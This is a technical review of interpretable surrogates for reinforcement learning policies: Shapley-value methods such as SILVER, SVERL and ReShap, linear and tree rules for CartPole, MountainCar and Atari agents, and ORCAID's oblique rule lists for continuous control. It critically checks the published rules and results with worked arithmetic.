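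The points SILVER selects in the third step then depend on how the credit is divided among the features. In the valley example, the centroids of the two actions are (0.18, 0.82) and (−0.18, −0.82). A vector's squared distances to the two centroids differ by 2.5 in the first and last rows of the table and by 4.0 in the other two. SILVER would therefore choose its boundary points from the first and last rows, which contain 80% of the visited states, even though the policy isn't at all undecided there.

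A stochastic policy avoids this problem if the Shapley values explain the probability of an action instead of the action itself. Their sum then varies continuously with the probability, and a state in which the policy chooses each action with probability 0.5 lies on the boundary. Li and colleagues give formulas for both cases but don't specify which they used for each target policy.

The number of boundary points is also unclear. The algorithm selects one point for each pair of clusters, so it selects only one when there are two actions. Qian and Zhao read it the same way, since they find 36 boundary points for a game with nine actions, one for each pair. But a linear boundary requires at least two points in MountainCar, which has two features, and at least four in CartPole, which has four. Li and colleagues must therefore have used more points than their algorithm produces, and they don't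 explain how they chose them.

### The CartPole rules

Li and colleagues trained the target policies with three common algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of every action and takes the highest-valued one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C) train a network that outputs action probabilities. In the rules, x is the cart's position, ẋ its velocity, θ the pole's angle and θ̇ its angular velocity. The agent pushes the cart left if the score is positive and right otherwise.

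| Target policy | Score f₀₁ |
|---|---|
| DQN | −0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018 |
| PPO | −0.193x − 0.523ẋ − θ − θ̇ + 0.0014 |
| A2C | −0.4875x − 0.9811ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ |

Suppose the cart is at rest in the centre, and the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and is falling further at 0.1 radians per second. The DQN score is −1.09 · 0.05 − 0.1 − 0.018 ≈ −0.17, so the agent pushes right and moves the cart under the pole. The scores for PPO and A2C are −0.149 and −0.155, so all three rules give the same action.

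The weight of the angular velocity θ̇ is exactly −1 in every rule. This suggests that Li and colleagues used regression to predict θ̇ at the boundary from the other three features, then moved every term to one side of the equation. The other weights are therefore relative to the weight of θ̇.

All the features have negative weights, so a push to the right is more likely when the cart is to the right of the centre. This push moves the cart further away, but it also tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to move left to catch it. A controller therefore has to push the cart away from the centre before it can bring it back.

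The rules differ mainly in the weight of the position relative to that of the angle, which is 0.46 for DQN and 0.45 for A2C, but only 0.19 for PPO. The rules can therefore disagree when the cart is far from the centre. An example is a cart at rest one unit to the right, with a pole that leans 0.1 radians to the left and is falling further left at 0.3 radians per second.

| Target policy | Score | Push |
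|---|---|---|
| DQN | −0.109 | right |
| PPO | 0.208 | left |
| A2C | −0.079 | right |

According to the rules, the PPO agent catches the pole immediately, while the other two let it lean further to bring the cart back to the centre. This may not be true of the policies themselves, because Li and colleagues give only one rule for each algorithm and don't report how much the weights change with other boundary points or another training run. If a well-trained agent keeps the cart near the centre, few boundary states contain much information about the effect of position, so the weight on position could easily be inaccurate.

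In 10 test episodes, all three surrogates earned the maximum return of 500. A linear rule is therefore enough to balance the pole, but the returns don't show that each rule describes its own target policy, because the three rules prescribe different actions in some states and still earn the same return. The PPO rule, for example, would earn the same return if it were presented as the explanation of the DQN policy.

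### The MountainCar rules

In MountainCar, a car must reach the top of the hill on the right, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The car has to swing back and forth to build enough momentum. The reward is −1 for every step, so a faster agent has a higher return. A state consists of the car's position x and velocity ẋ, and action 0 accelerates left.

Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, a page of the Gymnasium documentation, lists a range of −1.2 to 0.6 for the position and −0.07 to 0.07 for the velocity. These ranges cap each score, which is largest when the car is as far right as possible and moving left at full speed.

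| Target policy | Score f₀₁ | Largest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.013x − ẋ + 0.0033 | 0.081 |
| PPO | 0.35x − ẋ − 0.3 | −0.020 |
| A2C | 0.003x − ẋ − 0.12 | −0.048 |

The DQN rule is sensible because it roughly means "accelerate in the direction of travel", which is how a car in a valley gains momentum. At x = −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, the agent accelerates left if the car is moving left faster than 0.0032, and right otherwise. The threshold is also close to zero elsewhere.

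The scores for PPO and A2C can't be positive in any state, so an agent that follows either rule always accelerates right. This doesn't solve the task, because the engine changes the velocity by only 0.001 per step, while gravity changes it by up to 0.0025. A car that starts at rest at the bottom, at about −0.52, reaches about −0.24 before it rolls back, and it keeps repeating this swing without reaching the goal at 0.5. The standard version of the task ends an episode after 200 steps, so the return would be −200.

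Li and colleagues report very different results. In their 10 test episodes, the surrogates for PPO and A2C had higher returns than their target policies, and the surrogate for DQN had a slightly lower return than its target. The axis of their chart runs from −180 to −80, so a return of −200 would be off the chart. They therefore can't have tested the printed rules in the standard environment.

A possible explanation is that the regression used standardised features. The constant of −0.3 in the PPO rule would then be a threshold of 0.3 standard deviations, at which a car could plausibly switch direction. Rescaling both features to the range −1 to 1 would not be enough, because the PPO score could then become positive only at a leftward speed that a car starting at rest near the bottom never reaches while accelerating right.

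Neither the paper nor Li's project page, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values*, mentions any rescaling, and the project page repeats the PPO rule unchanged as an example of an equation that people can check. The environment may also have been modified, because Li and colleagues describe two actions, while the standard version has a third, "don't accelerate". These rules come from a January 2025 workshop paper, and *ReShap* cites a later version of it in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*.

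Linear rules have the advantage that a reader can find this problem with a few lines of arithmetic, which would be impossible with a neural network. But the problem also shows that a formula isn't a complete explanation unless the reader knows the units of its features.

Li and colleagues also emphasise that the returns of all three MountainCar surrogates varied less than those of the target policies. The project page reports a 23% reduction in variance across the tested environments, or a standard deviation about 12% smaller. With only 10 episodes, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

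Even if the differences are real, they make the surrogates worse explanations. A surrogate that reaches the goal sooner or more reliably than its target must act differently in some states. The states where the target policy wastes time are probably among those an engineer most wants to know about, and a surrogate that performs better there does not reveal them.

It would have been easy to measure agreement by running the target policy, applying the rule in every visited state and counting how often the actions match. Qian and Zhao credit Li and colleagues with this kind of fidelity score, but the workshop paper reports only returns. *ReShap* describes SILVER's rules as "potentially misaligned" with the target policies, because SILVER infers the actions from clusters. *ReShap* no longer uses boundary points. It fits its surrogates by plain imitation and uses Shapley values only to describe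 how the policy depends on its features.

### What the Shapley values themselves explain

Even without the linear rule, the Shapley values explain the policy one state at a time. Beechey and colleagues analyse what such values mean in a framework called SVERL. They show that Shapley values are the only way to divide an action's probability among the features that satisfies four conditions, including efficiency and symmetry. The division is therefore unique once v(C) is defined, but v(C) has more than one reasonable definition.

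Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs, each of which shows a direction and a distance to the destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and the car turns right. One possible agent follows the direction when it is visible and otherwise chooses at random. Another turns right if it sees either this direction or this distance, and otherwise chooses at random. Both agents always turn right when the whole sign is visible. For the first agent, the Shapley values are 0.5 for the direction and 0 for the distance. For the second, both are 0.25. The explanation therefore depends on what the agent would do with missing information, and watching it drive with complete information doesn't reveal that.

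Like Li and colleagues, Beechey and colleagues fill this gap by averaging over visited states. They prove that, among all policies that see only the known features, the averaged policy has the smallest mean squared difference from the original. This makes it a natural choice, but the agent wouldn't necessarily follow it if a sensor failed.

Averaging over visited states also gives credit to features that the policy doesn't use. In the valley example, the policy ignores the position, but the position still has a Shapley value of 0.3 or −0.3 in every state because it helps predict the velocity. The car would behave the same if its position sensor failed, although an engineer could conclude otherwise from these values.

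The alternative is to replace a missing feature with values drawn from all visited states, regardless of the known features. The position then gets a value of 0, and the velocity gets 1 or −1. However, this also evaluates the policy on combinations of feature values that never occur together, where its output may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the average over matching visited states, but their framework allows either.

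The valley example also shows why SILVER's boundary points are sensitive to this choice. With the alternative definition, all states with the same action have the same Shapley vector, so boundary states cannot be distinguished from the others.

Beechey and colleagues also distinguish three things that a Shapley value can explain: the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of the outcomes. At the first junction, the routes to the left and right are equally long, so the direction on the sign influences which way the car turns but not how far it has to drive. The distance on the sign doesn't influence an agent that only follows directions, but it helps an observer predict how long the trip will be.

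SILVER uses Shapley values only to explain the agent's behaviour. A large value for the pole's angle in CartPole means that knowing the angle changes the agent's push, not that the pole would fall without this knowledge. To explain the outcome, SVERL computes the expected return if the agent chooses its action without the angle in this one state and follows its usual policy everywhere else. Knowing the angle would often change this return very little, since an agent can usually correct a single bad push.

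SVERL also explains the probability of each action separately, while SILVER's version for deterministic policies averages the numbers that stand for the actions. This makes no difference when the only actions are 0 and 1, because the average is the probability of action 1. It would matter with MountainCar's three standard actions, because the average of 0 (accelerate left) and 2 (accelerate right) is 1, which stands for "don't accelerate", even if the policy never chooses that action.

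### Computing Shapley values faster

Exact Shapley values require computing v(C) for every set of features: 4 sets in MountainCar, 16 in CartPole and more than a billion for a state with 30 features. Each v(C) is also an average over states, which is hard to compute when the features are continuous because the agent rarely visits two states with exactly the same angle.

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate both quantities. One network learns to predict the policy's action probabilities from states in which some features are hidden. It can't distinguish states that differ only in the hidden features, so its error is smallest when it predicts their mean action probabilities, which are v(C). Another network learns to output the Shapley values of any state directly, and a final correction makes them add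 up to the right total. Beechey and Şimşek prove that both networks would give exact values for the states the policy visits if they were flexible enough and perfectly trained.

Outcomes are harder to approximate because each combination of a state and a set of hidden features defines a slightly different policy with its own expected return. Beechey and Şimşek train a single value network for all these policies by giving it the state to be explained and the set of hidden features as additional inputs.

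After training, explaining another state takes little extra computation, and the networks can be updated as the policy changes. But the explanation of one neural network depends on the accuracy of others. The final correction guarantees that the Shapley values have the right sum, so a correct sum is no evidence that the individual values are correct.

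## Linear models and decision trees as surrogates for Atari agents

SILVER, the method of Li and colleagues, works for policies with two actions and a few named features. In an Atari game, the agent sees an image and chooses from up to 18 actions. Qian and colleagues adapted SILVER to two Atari games in October 2025. Their main change, RL-guided labelling, labels each boundary point with the action the target policy takes there. The successor method, *ReShap* (November 2026), fits its surrogates to every state the policy visited instead of to boundary points.

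Both papers compare decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression. Trees often keep most of the target policy's return, though the trees that achieved the returns reported in *ReShap* are larger than the ones shown in the paper. Linear regression usually does worst, mainly because it treats the numbers that label the actions as quantities.

### From images to 16 features

In MsPacman, the agent eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. In RoadRunner, it collects seed while a coyote chases it. The games have 9 and 18 actions. The researchers trained target policies for both with DQN, PPO and A2C, and both papers follow the same outline:

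1. A convolutional network, a neural network designed for images, turns four successive frames of 84 × 84 pixels into 16 numbers, which serve as the features.
2. The researchers run the target policy for 1,000 episodes and record the states and actions.
3. They compute the Shapley values of the 16 features.
4. They fit surrogates that predict the policy's action from the features.

The convolutional network appears to be part of the target policy, since the researchers use the standard image encoder of Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms. If so, a surrogate replaces only the last part of the policy's network. It can show how the policy chooses an action from 16 numbers, but not how it computes those numbers from the image.

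### Boundary points with more than two actions

SILVER groups Shapley vectors into one cluster per action. For each pair of clusters, it looks for a vector about equally far from both centroids. Nine actions give 36 pairs, and 18 give 153.

With more than two clusters, such a vector may not be on a boundary. Suppose there is one feature, and three clusters have centroids at 0, 4 and 10. The point halfway between the first and third centroids is 5, which is well inside the second cluster. SILVER would treat this point as a boundary between the first and third actions, although the clusters suggest that the policy takes the second action there. Qian and colleagues argue that distances therefore no longer reliably indicate which action a boundary point represents.

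RL-guided labelling solves this part of the problem. The researchers look up the state behind each boundary point, run the policy on it and use the resulting action as the label.

The labels also show that the clusters don't match the actions. Qian and colleagues list the first ten boundary points for the DQN agent in MsPacman. If the list follows the order of their algorithm, the first eight points lie between cluster 1 and each of the other eight clusters. The policy takes action 6 at four of these points, action 7 at three and action 2 at one. If every cluster represented a different action, only cluster 1's action could appear more than once, but actions 6 and 7 both do. The lists for PPO and A2C have the same problem.

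One reason is that the policies don't use all the available actions. The logistic surrogate for the PPO agent in MsPacman has equations for only four actions, yet the clustering step always produces nine clusters.

The choice of points still depends on distances between Shapley vectors, so better labels don't improve it. There are also only 36 points, and the researchers fitted 36 numbers to them, nine in each of that logistic surrogate's four equations. A model with this many fitted numbers can match the points well and still be wrong about the thousands of other states in a game.

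### Fitting the surrogate to all visited states

*ReShap* uses plain imitation instead. For the A2C agent in MsPacman, the training data grew from 36 boundary points to 173,506 states, each labelled with the action the policy took. The surrogate therefore learns from the states the agent encounters, in proportion to how often they occur.

The Shapley values now only rank the features by their average influence on the policy, and this ranking can conflict with the surrogate.

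The researchers also compared the two methods on CartPole, where both kinds of linear rule earned similar returns. They say they built SILVER's rules from newly trained agents, but the rules they print match Li and colleagues' published rules to the last digit. The comparison therefore shows only that both sets of rules can balance the pole.

### Returns in three environments

*ReShap* adds a third environment, LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land gently between two flags. It has four actions and eight physical features, such as height, velocity and angle. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of its target's.

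| Environment | Target policy | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
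| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Trees have the highest return in four rows and logistic regression in three, and the researchers conclude that neither is better overall. The large negative percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the target's return. A surrogate return of −300 is −150% of a target return of 200, but −1,500% of a target return of 20. The researchers describe the A2C and DQN agents as the weaker ones in LunarLander, which may explain much of the difference between the last three rows.

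*ReShap* shows the trees cut down to three levels so that people can read them, but it reports return and fidelity for the full trees. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight leaves, so it can choose among at most eight of RoadRunner's 18 actions. A full tree fitted to more than 100,000 states could have thousands of leaves. The high returns therefore don't show that a tree small enough to read can play the game.

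Logistic regression doesn't have this problem, because the printed equations are the ones used to play the games. Its lower returns in MsPacman may not mean that the policy is too complex for a linear model. By default, Stable-Baselines3 puts only one linear layer after its image encoder. If the researchers kept this setting, the policy picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the 16 features, and a well-fitted logistic regression could copy it almost exactly.

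The table omits the A2C agents in the two Atari games because each took the same action throughout its recorded runs, action 8 in MsPacman and action 4 in RoadRunner. The rule "always take action 8" therefore imitates the MsPacman agent with a fidelity and a relative return of 100%. The decision tree is a single leaf, the linear regression is the constant 8, and logistic regression can't be fitted because it needs at least two different actions. The researchers acknowledge that these results are uninformative.

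It is less clear that "always take action 8" describes the trained A2C policy. In October 2025, the boundary points for an A2C agent in MsPacman had the labels 1, 5, 7 and 8. The later agent may have been a different one, but how the agent chooses actions could also matter. *ReShap* records deterministic runs, in which the agent always takes its most likely action. Suppose a policy gives action 8 a 30% probability in every state and every other action a lower one. It would take action 8 at every step of a deterministic run, but at only about 30% of steps if it sampled its actions from these probabilities, as A2C does during training.

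### High fidelity with a low return, and the reverse

Qian and colleagues highlight two surrogates for which fidelity was a poor indicator of return. In MsPacman, the logistic surrogate for the PPO agent chose the same action as its target in 82.9% of states but had a low return. In RoadRunner, the decision tree for the DQN agent agreed with its target in only 54.7% of states but had a slightly higher return than the target.

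The MsPacman result is possible because some states matter much more than others. Ms. Pac-Man spends much of her time in corridors, where many actions have the same effect. At a junction with a ghost nearby, a single wrong turn can lose a life. A surrogate that agrees with the policy in the corridors but makes its mistakes at the junctions can have high fidelity and still play badly.

Errors also accumulate. With a fidelity of 82.9%, the surrogate differs from the target about once every six steps. If the errors were independent, the chance of 20 matching actions in a row would be about 2%. After a wrong turn, the surrogate may reach parts of the maze that the target rarely visits, where a model fitted to 36 points has little data. Qian and colleagues average fidelity over 100 episodes but don't specify whether the target or the surrogate plays them. If the target plays, the score leaves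 out everything that would happen after the surrogate took a different action.

The RoadRunner result could have an equally simple cause. The 18 actions are nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button, so in any state where the button makes no difference, the surrogate can pick the "wrong" one of two equivalent actions. If the button never made a difference, a surrogate that always moved the joystick correctly but pressed the button at random would have a fidelity of about 50% and the same return as its target.

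A surrogate can also outperform a weak target by disagreeing with it, most clearly for the DQN agent in LunarLander. The decision tree has a fidelity of 78.0% and earns 45.6% of the agent's return, while the logistic surrogate has a lower fidelity of 73.0% but earns 198.4%. The logistic surrogate must be avoiding some of the agent's mistakes.

To find out which of these causes applies, the researchers would have to examine the states where surrogate and target disagree and estimate how much each disagreement affects return. Neither paper does this. *ReShap* treats return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the neural network with a simpler controller, but not for someone who wants to understand it, because a surrogate that plays better than the network does not show the network's mistakes.

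### Action numbers are not quantities

The linear surrogate predicts an action's number and rounds it to a whole number. Qian and colleagues round down, while *ReShap* rounds to the nearest valid number. In one MsPacman state, the later surrogate for the PPO agent gives 6.76, which rounds to action 7, whereas rounding down would give action 6. These are opposite moves in the game's standard numbering, where action 6 is up and left and action 7 is down and right.

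The numbers are only labels, but linear regression assumes that action 2 is between actions 1 and 3. In LunarLander, action 0 does nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. For one example state, the logistic surrogate of the PPO agent gives these probabilities:

| Action | Number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0 | 0.03 |
| left engine | 1 | 0.38 |
| main engine | 2 | 0.28 |
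| right engine | 3 | 0.31 |

The logistic surrogate fires the left engine. The average of the action numbers, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.38 + 2 · 0.28 + 3 · 0.31 = 1.87, which rounds to 2, the main engine, even though that is the least likely of the three. The linear surrogate makes this mistake. Its printed equation gives 1.92 for the same state, which also rounds to 2. Numbering the engines differently might change its choice, even with the same policy.

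The action numbering can also make an important feature look unimportant in the linear surrogate. According to the Shapley values, vertical velocity influences the DQN agent in LunarLander more than any other feature, but its weight in the agent's linear surrogate is only −0.03, compared with −1.19 for height. In the logistic surrogate, a faster fall raises the score of the main engine and lowers the scores of all the other actions. The main engine is number 2, so switching to it from engines 1 and 3 hardly changes the average number, which may explain the small linear weight.

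*ReShap* calls this use of linear regression "ill-posed" but keeps it in the comparison. The problem doesn't arise when there are only two actions, which is why SILVER could use linear regression for CartPole. Logistic regression avoids the problem for any number of actions by computing a separate weighted sum for each one. Its decision boundaries are also linear, so the poor results of linear regression are not evidence that linear boundaries are unsuitable for these policies.

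### Features without names

In LunarLander, a reader can check a surrogate against common sense. The printed tree for the PPO agent first tests the vertical velocity. If the lander is falling fast enough and is not rotating too far in one direction, the tree's output is to fire the main engine.

The Atari surrogates don't allow this. For one MsPacman state, the tree for the PPO agent gives the following path:

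- feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81;
- feature 7 is 0.00, which is not above 1.97;
- feature 11 is 11.71, which is not above 20.08;
- the action is therefore 7.

The leaf contains 76,141 recorded states, and the policy took action 7 in 99.7% of them, so the path accurately summarizes what the policy did. But nobody knows whether feature 13 reflects a nearby ghost, a row of pellets or a mixture of several things. The linear surrogate has the same problem. It gives feature 13 a weight of 0.272, so increasing the feature by 10 raises the predicted action number by 2.72, but readers can't learn anything about the game from this.

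The features can also change when an agent is retrained. In October 2025, feature 12 had the largest influence on the PPO agent in MsPacman, with values in the thousands. In the later tree, the path above uses features 13, 7 and 11, with values below 12. A feature's number is only its position in one network's output, so a reader can't apply what they learned about feature 12 in one agent to another agent.

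The researchers prompted a language model to turn the surrogates into sentences that give a reason in terms of the game. For the path above, the model wrote that feature 13 exceeded its threshold while features 7 and 11 fell below theirs. This repeats the tree in words, because the model had no information about what the features mean.

Both papers list the loss of meaning as a limitation and propose using vision-language models to obtain named features. This might work, but the surrogate would then depend on how accurately another neural network names what is in the image.

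### The human study

The researchers also tested whether people can use a decision tree for the PPO agent in MsPacman. The study reported in October 2025 had 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* reports 50 participants. Participants saw game states together with the tree and had to work out which action the tree would output. After four questions, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers also recorded how long each answer took.

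The four questions in *ReShap* fit the tree from October 2025, not the tree that the paper says they are based on. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the printed tree's example path uses features 13, 7 and 11. In the second question, for example, feature 12 is 6,892.513, feature 4 is 765.015 and feature 2 is 6,187.522, all below the thresholds on a path that leads to action 7 in the older tree. The participants therefore probably saw a tree fitted to 36 boundary points, the approach that *ReShap* had abandoned.

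The papers conclude that people can understand and trust the surrogates, but neither gives the share of correct answers or the average trust rating in its text. Even a perfect score would prove little, because an answer counted as correct if it matched the tree, even if the neural network would have acted differently. The second question only requires comparing two numbers, so people can answer it without having seen the game.

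The trust ratings are also hard to interpret. A high rating is good only if the tree is trustworthy, and participants who saw only unnamed features could not judge whether it was. A more informative test would have people predict what the original agent will do in new game situations, with and without the tree. The researchers plan studies with more environments and other kinds of surrogate.

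## Rules with linear models for continuous control

Many control policies output a number, such as a torque or a steering angle, instead of choosing from a list of actions. Linear regression suits these policies because their outputs are real quantities, unlike the action numbers in an Atari game. A single linear model is too crude for most of them, so *ORCAID* divides the state space into regions and fits a separate linear model in each. The explanation is a list of rules of the form "if the state is in this region, the action is this weighted sum".

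### Where a single line fails

Suppose a controller pushes a cart towards position 0 with a force of −2x, where x is the cart's position, but the motor can only produce forces between −1 and 1. The controller then has three linear pieces:

- a force of 1 if x is below −0.5;
- a force of −2x if x is between −0.5 and 0.5;
- a force of −1 if x is above 0.5.

The line that fits this controller best depends on where the cart goes. The table assumes positions spread evenly over a range.

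| Range of positions | Slope of the best line | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | −1.38 | 0.19 |
| −2 to 2 | −0.73 | 0.34 |

Near the target, the controller reacts almost three times as strongly as a slope of −0.73 implies, and beyond 0.5 it doesn't react to changes in position at all. The slope wrongly suggests a gentle controller that pushes harder the further away the cart is. A reader comparing the slopes in the last two rows might also mistake them for slopes from different controllers.

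In this example, a single line would work if its output were also limited to between −1 and 1. But policies can change their behaviour for other reasons, as when a car must build up momentum before it climbs. Cubist, one of the methods that *ORCAID* tests, becomes a single linear model when restricted to one rule. This model achieved 32% of the target policy's return in MountainCar with continuous acceleration, 47% in Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pendulum up and balance it, and 42% in LunarLander. The exception was Inverted Pendulum, a balancing task similar to CartPole, where it achieved 101%.

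Neural network policies are often made of linear pieces. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) studied networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Each combination of active and inactive units defines a region where the action is an exact linear function of the state. For a simulated running robot, training increased the number of crossings between regions along the final policy's path by only about 50%. Most of these divisions therefore existed before training, so a surrogate may be able to approximate the policy with far fewer regions.

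### Earlier trees with linear models

A decision tree can divide the state space, with a linear model in each leaf. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, used such trees to imitate the action values of deep Q-networks. In CartPole, a surrogate with about 416 leaves had an average return of 147.9, compared with 175.5 for the network. Li and colleagues needed only one linear rule to solve the same task, but action values are harder to imitate than the choice between two actions, which depends only on which value is larger.

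A closer fit to the values didn't guarantee better play. In MountainCar, an older method, M5, had a lower root-mean-square error than the U-tree (0.24 versus 0.94) but also a lower return (−178.7 versus −154.6). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the data, which included many poor actions from early in the network's training. M5 fitted all the data equally, while their U-tree gave more weight to recent examples.

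*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) uses a linear model tree to imitate a policy that docks a simulated vessel from up to 400 metres away. The policy receives nine features and sets the forces of three thrusters and the angles of two of them, all of which are continuous. The tree had 681 leaves, and its average errors were between 7.6% and 9.3% of each output's range. It hit obstacles about 3% more often than the policy. The two behaved most differently in runs where the policy failed, which an engineer would most want explained.

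A follow-up, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022), made the tree split first on the ship's position, then on the nearest obstacle, then on velocity. With this order, a tree with 100 leaves had average errors of 1.8% to 2.7%, compared with 3.8% to 7.8% for a tree with 467 leaves and no fixed order. The size of a surrogate therefore depends on how well the algorithm searches as well as how complicated the policy is.

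To explain an action, Gjærum and colleagues multiply each feature by its weight in the current leaf and compare the products. They acknowledge that this ignores the conditions that led to the leaf. In the cart example, the position has a weight of zero wherever the force is 1 or −1, so it would be given no importance, even though it is the only reason for the push.

### Conditions that combine features

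Most decision trees compare one feature with a threshold at each branch. An oblique condition compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold:

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ ≤ b

The boundary is a flat surface that can lie at any angle. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) points out that a one-feature condition is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

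Suppose a robot brakes whenever its speed is greater than its distance from a wall, with both scaled from 0 to 1. The oblique condition "speed − distance > 0" describes this exactly. A tree with one-feature thresholds has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. With nine thresholds, the tree chooses the wrong action for at least 5% of all combinations of speed and distance, and reducing the error to 1% takes 49 thresholds.

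Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg (1994), in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, already found that oblique trees are often much smaller. Gjærum and colleagues decided against them because they take longer to build and because a condition on a sum of several angles and velocities is harder to read than one like "speed above 0.5".

### How ORCAID learns its rules

The algorithm has five steps:

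1. **Sampling.** ORCAID runs the target policy and clusters the states it visits. It then adds small random changes to the cluster centres and records the target's action in each of the resulting states. Clustering prevents places where the agent spends most of its time from dominating the fit.
2. **Splitting.** It fits a linear model to all the samples. If the error is too large, it tries many random oblique boundaries, each passing through a few of the samples, and fits a linear model on each side. It adjusts the best boundary with an evolutionary search, then repeats the process on each side.
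3. **Pruning.** It removes features from the linear models if their weights are tiny or if removing them hardly increases the error.
4. **Merging.** It joins neighbouring regions if one linear model fits both well enough, and simplifies the conditions that define them.
5. **Correction.** It runs the surrogate, adds states where the surrogate's action is far from the target's, and fits the rules again.

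When a policy controls several motors, ORCAID uses the same regions for all of them, with a separate linear model for each motor, so a reader has to find the right region only once. It chooses the boundaries that give the lowest average error. However, motors may need different regions, which can make a shared list longer than separate ones. If one motor's force has three pieces that depend on distance and another's has three that depend on speed, separate lists need six rules in total, but a shared list needs nine regions.

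One surrogate for Pendulum has four rules. They use the cosine x and sine y of the pendulum's angle and its angular velocity ω, all scaled from 0 to 1. Two of them are:

- If 0.24y + 0.97ω ≥ 0.60 and 0.19x + 0.41y + 0.89ω < 0.87, the torque is −1.11x − 1.04y − 1.41ω + 3.47.
- If 0.24y + 0.97ω < 0.60 and −0.30x + 0.39y + 0.87ω ≥ 0.33, the torque is 2.54x − 1.05y − 1.55.

If the scaling uses the physical limits, a pendulum that hangs straight down has x = 0 and y = 0.5, and ω = 0.5 means it isn't moving. The surrogate switches between these two rules at ω ≈ 0.495. The torque is about 2.2 just above that value and about −2.1 just below it. The motor can only apply torques between −2 and 2, so the agent pushes as hard as it can in the direction of motion, which is a sensible way to build up a swing.

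The rules make less sense when the pendulum is upright. A motionless, upright pendulum needs no torque, but its state is almost exactly on the boundary between several regions, whose formulas give torques from about 0.5 to 1.5. ORCAID fits each region separately, so neighbouring formulas can give different torques where their regions meet.

### Accuracy and size

The size of a surrogate is the number of nonzero weights in its conditions, plus the number of times its rules refer to a condition, plus the number of nonzero coefficients in its linear models, including constants. For example, one surrogate for MountainCar has two rules that each refer to the same three conditions, for a total of six references. Its conditions contain five nonzero weights and its linear models contain five nonzero coefficients, so its size is 5 + 6 + 5 = 16.

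The researchers compared ORCAID with three other methods:

- An ordinary decision tree has one-feature thresholds and a constant action in each leaf.
- Cubist also has one-feature thresholds, but each of its rules has a linear model. It produces a separate list for each motor.
- RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, takes rules from many decision trees and adds them to a single linear model as yes-or-no features. As *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble* (2023) explains, a penalty on the weights then removes most of the rules.

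They trained three target policies for each of nine tasks and fitted each surrogate three times. Each cell in the table gives the surrogate's return as a percentage of the target's, its mean squared error on test states (multiplied by 1,000) and its size. Errors can be compared only within a row.

| Task | ORCAID | Decision tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 98%, 17, 24 | 99%, 20, 185 | 97%, 22, 49 | 82%, 36, 61 |
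| Pendulum | 92%, 24, 59 | 93%, 37, 1,625 | 95%, 21, 250 | 60%, 104, 43 |
| LunarLander | 90%, 71, 316 | 39%, 102, 4,099 | 88%, 64, 1,161 | 79%, 100, 137 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84%, 15, 19 | 85%, 7, 848 | 82%, 8, 27 | 78%, 13, 61 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103%, 12, 146 | 5%, 42, 4,147 | 69%, 12, 1,595 | 7%, 43, 94 |
| Reacher | 80%, 3, 457 | 56%, 7, 3,328 | 81%, 2, 4,820 | 42%, 8, 212 |
| Swimmer | 90%, 59, 62 | 95%, 58, 2,384 | 101%, 36, 2,761 | 87%, 65, 109 |
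| Hopper | 89%, 51, 720 | 17%, 56, 4,238 | 86%, 46, 850 | 85%, 77, 287 |
| Half Cheetah | 78%, 51, 3,215 | 47%, 72, 6,032 | 85%, 42, 7,500 | 46%, 81, 721 |

Rewards in Pendulum and Reacher are penalties, so their percentages must be the target's return divided by the surrogate's. A score of 80% in Reacher then means that the surrogate's penalties were 25% larger than the target's.

ORCAID clearly improves on ordinary trees, which either are many times larger or perform much worse. ORCAID's advantage over Cubist is its smaller size. Cubist had a lower test error in seven of the nine tasks and the same error in another, although the researchers describe ORCAID as more accurate than existing methods.

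That advantage is smaller than it appears in the table, because the researchers chose each method's model mainly for its return. In Swimmer, the chosen Cubist model has up to 110 rules and a size of 2,761. With at most ten rules, Cubist had a size of about 200, a return of 95% and an error of 49. That smaller model is still three times the size of ORCAID's, but it is more accurate and has a higher return. In Inverted Pendulum, the single linear model with a return of 101% has a size of 4, so dividing the state space made the surrogate larger without improving its return.

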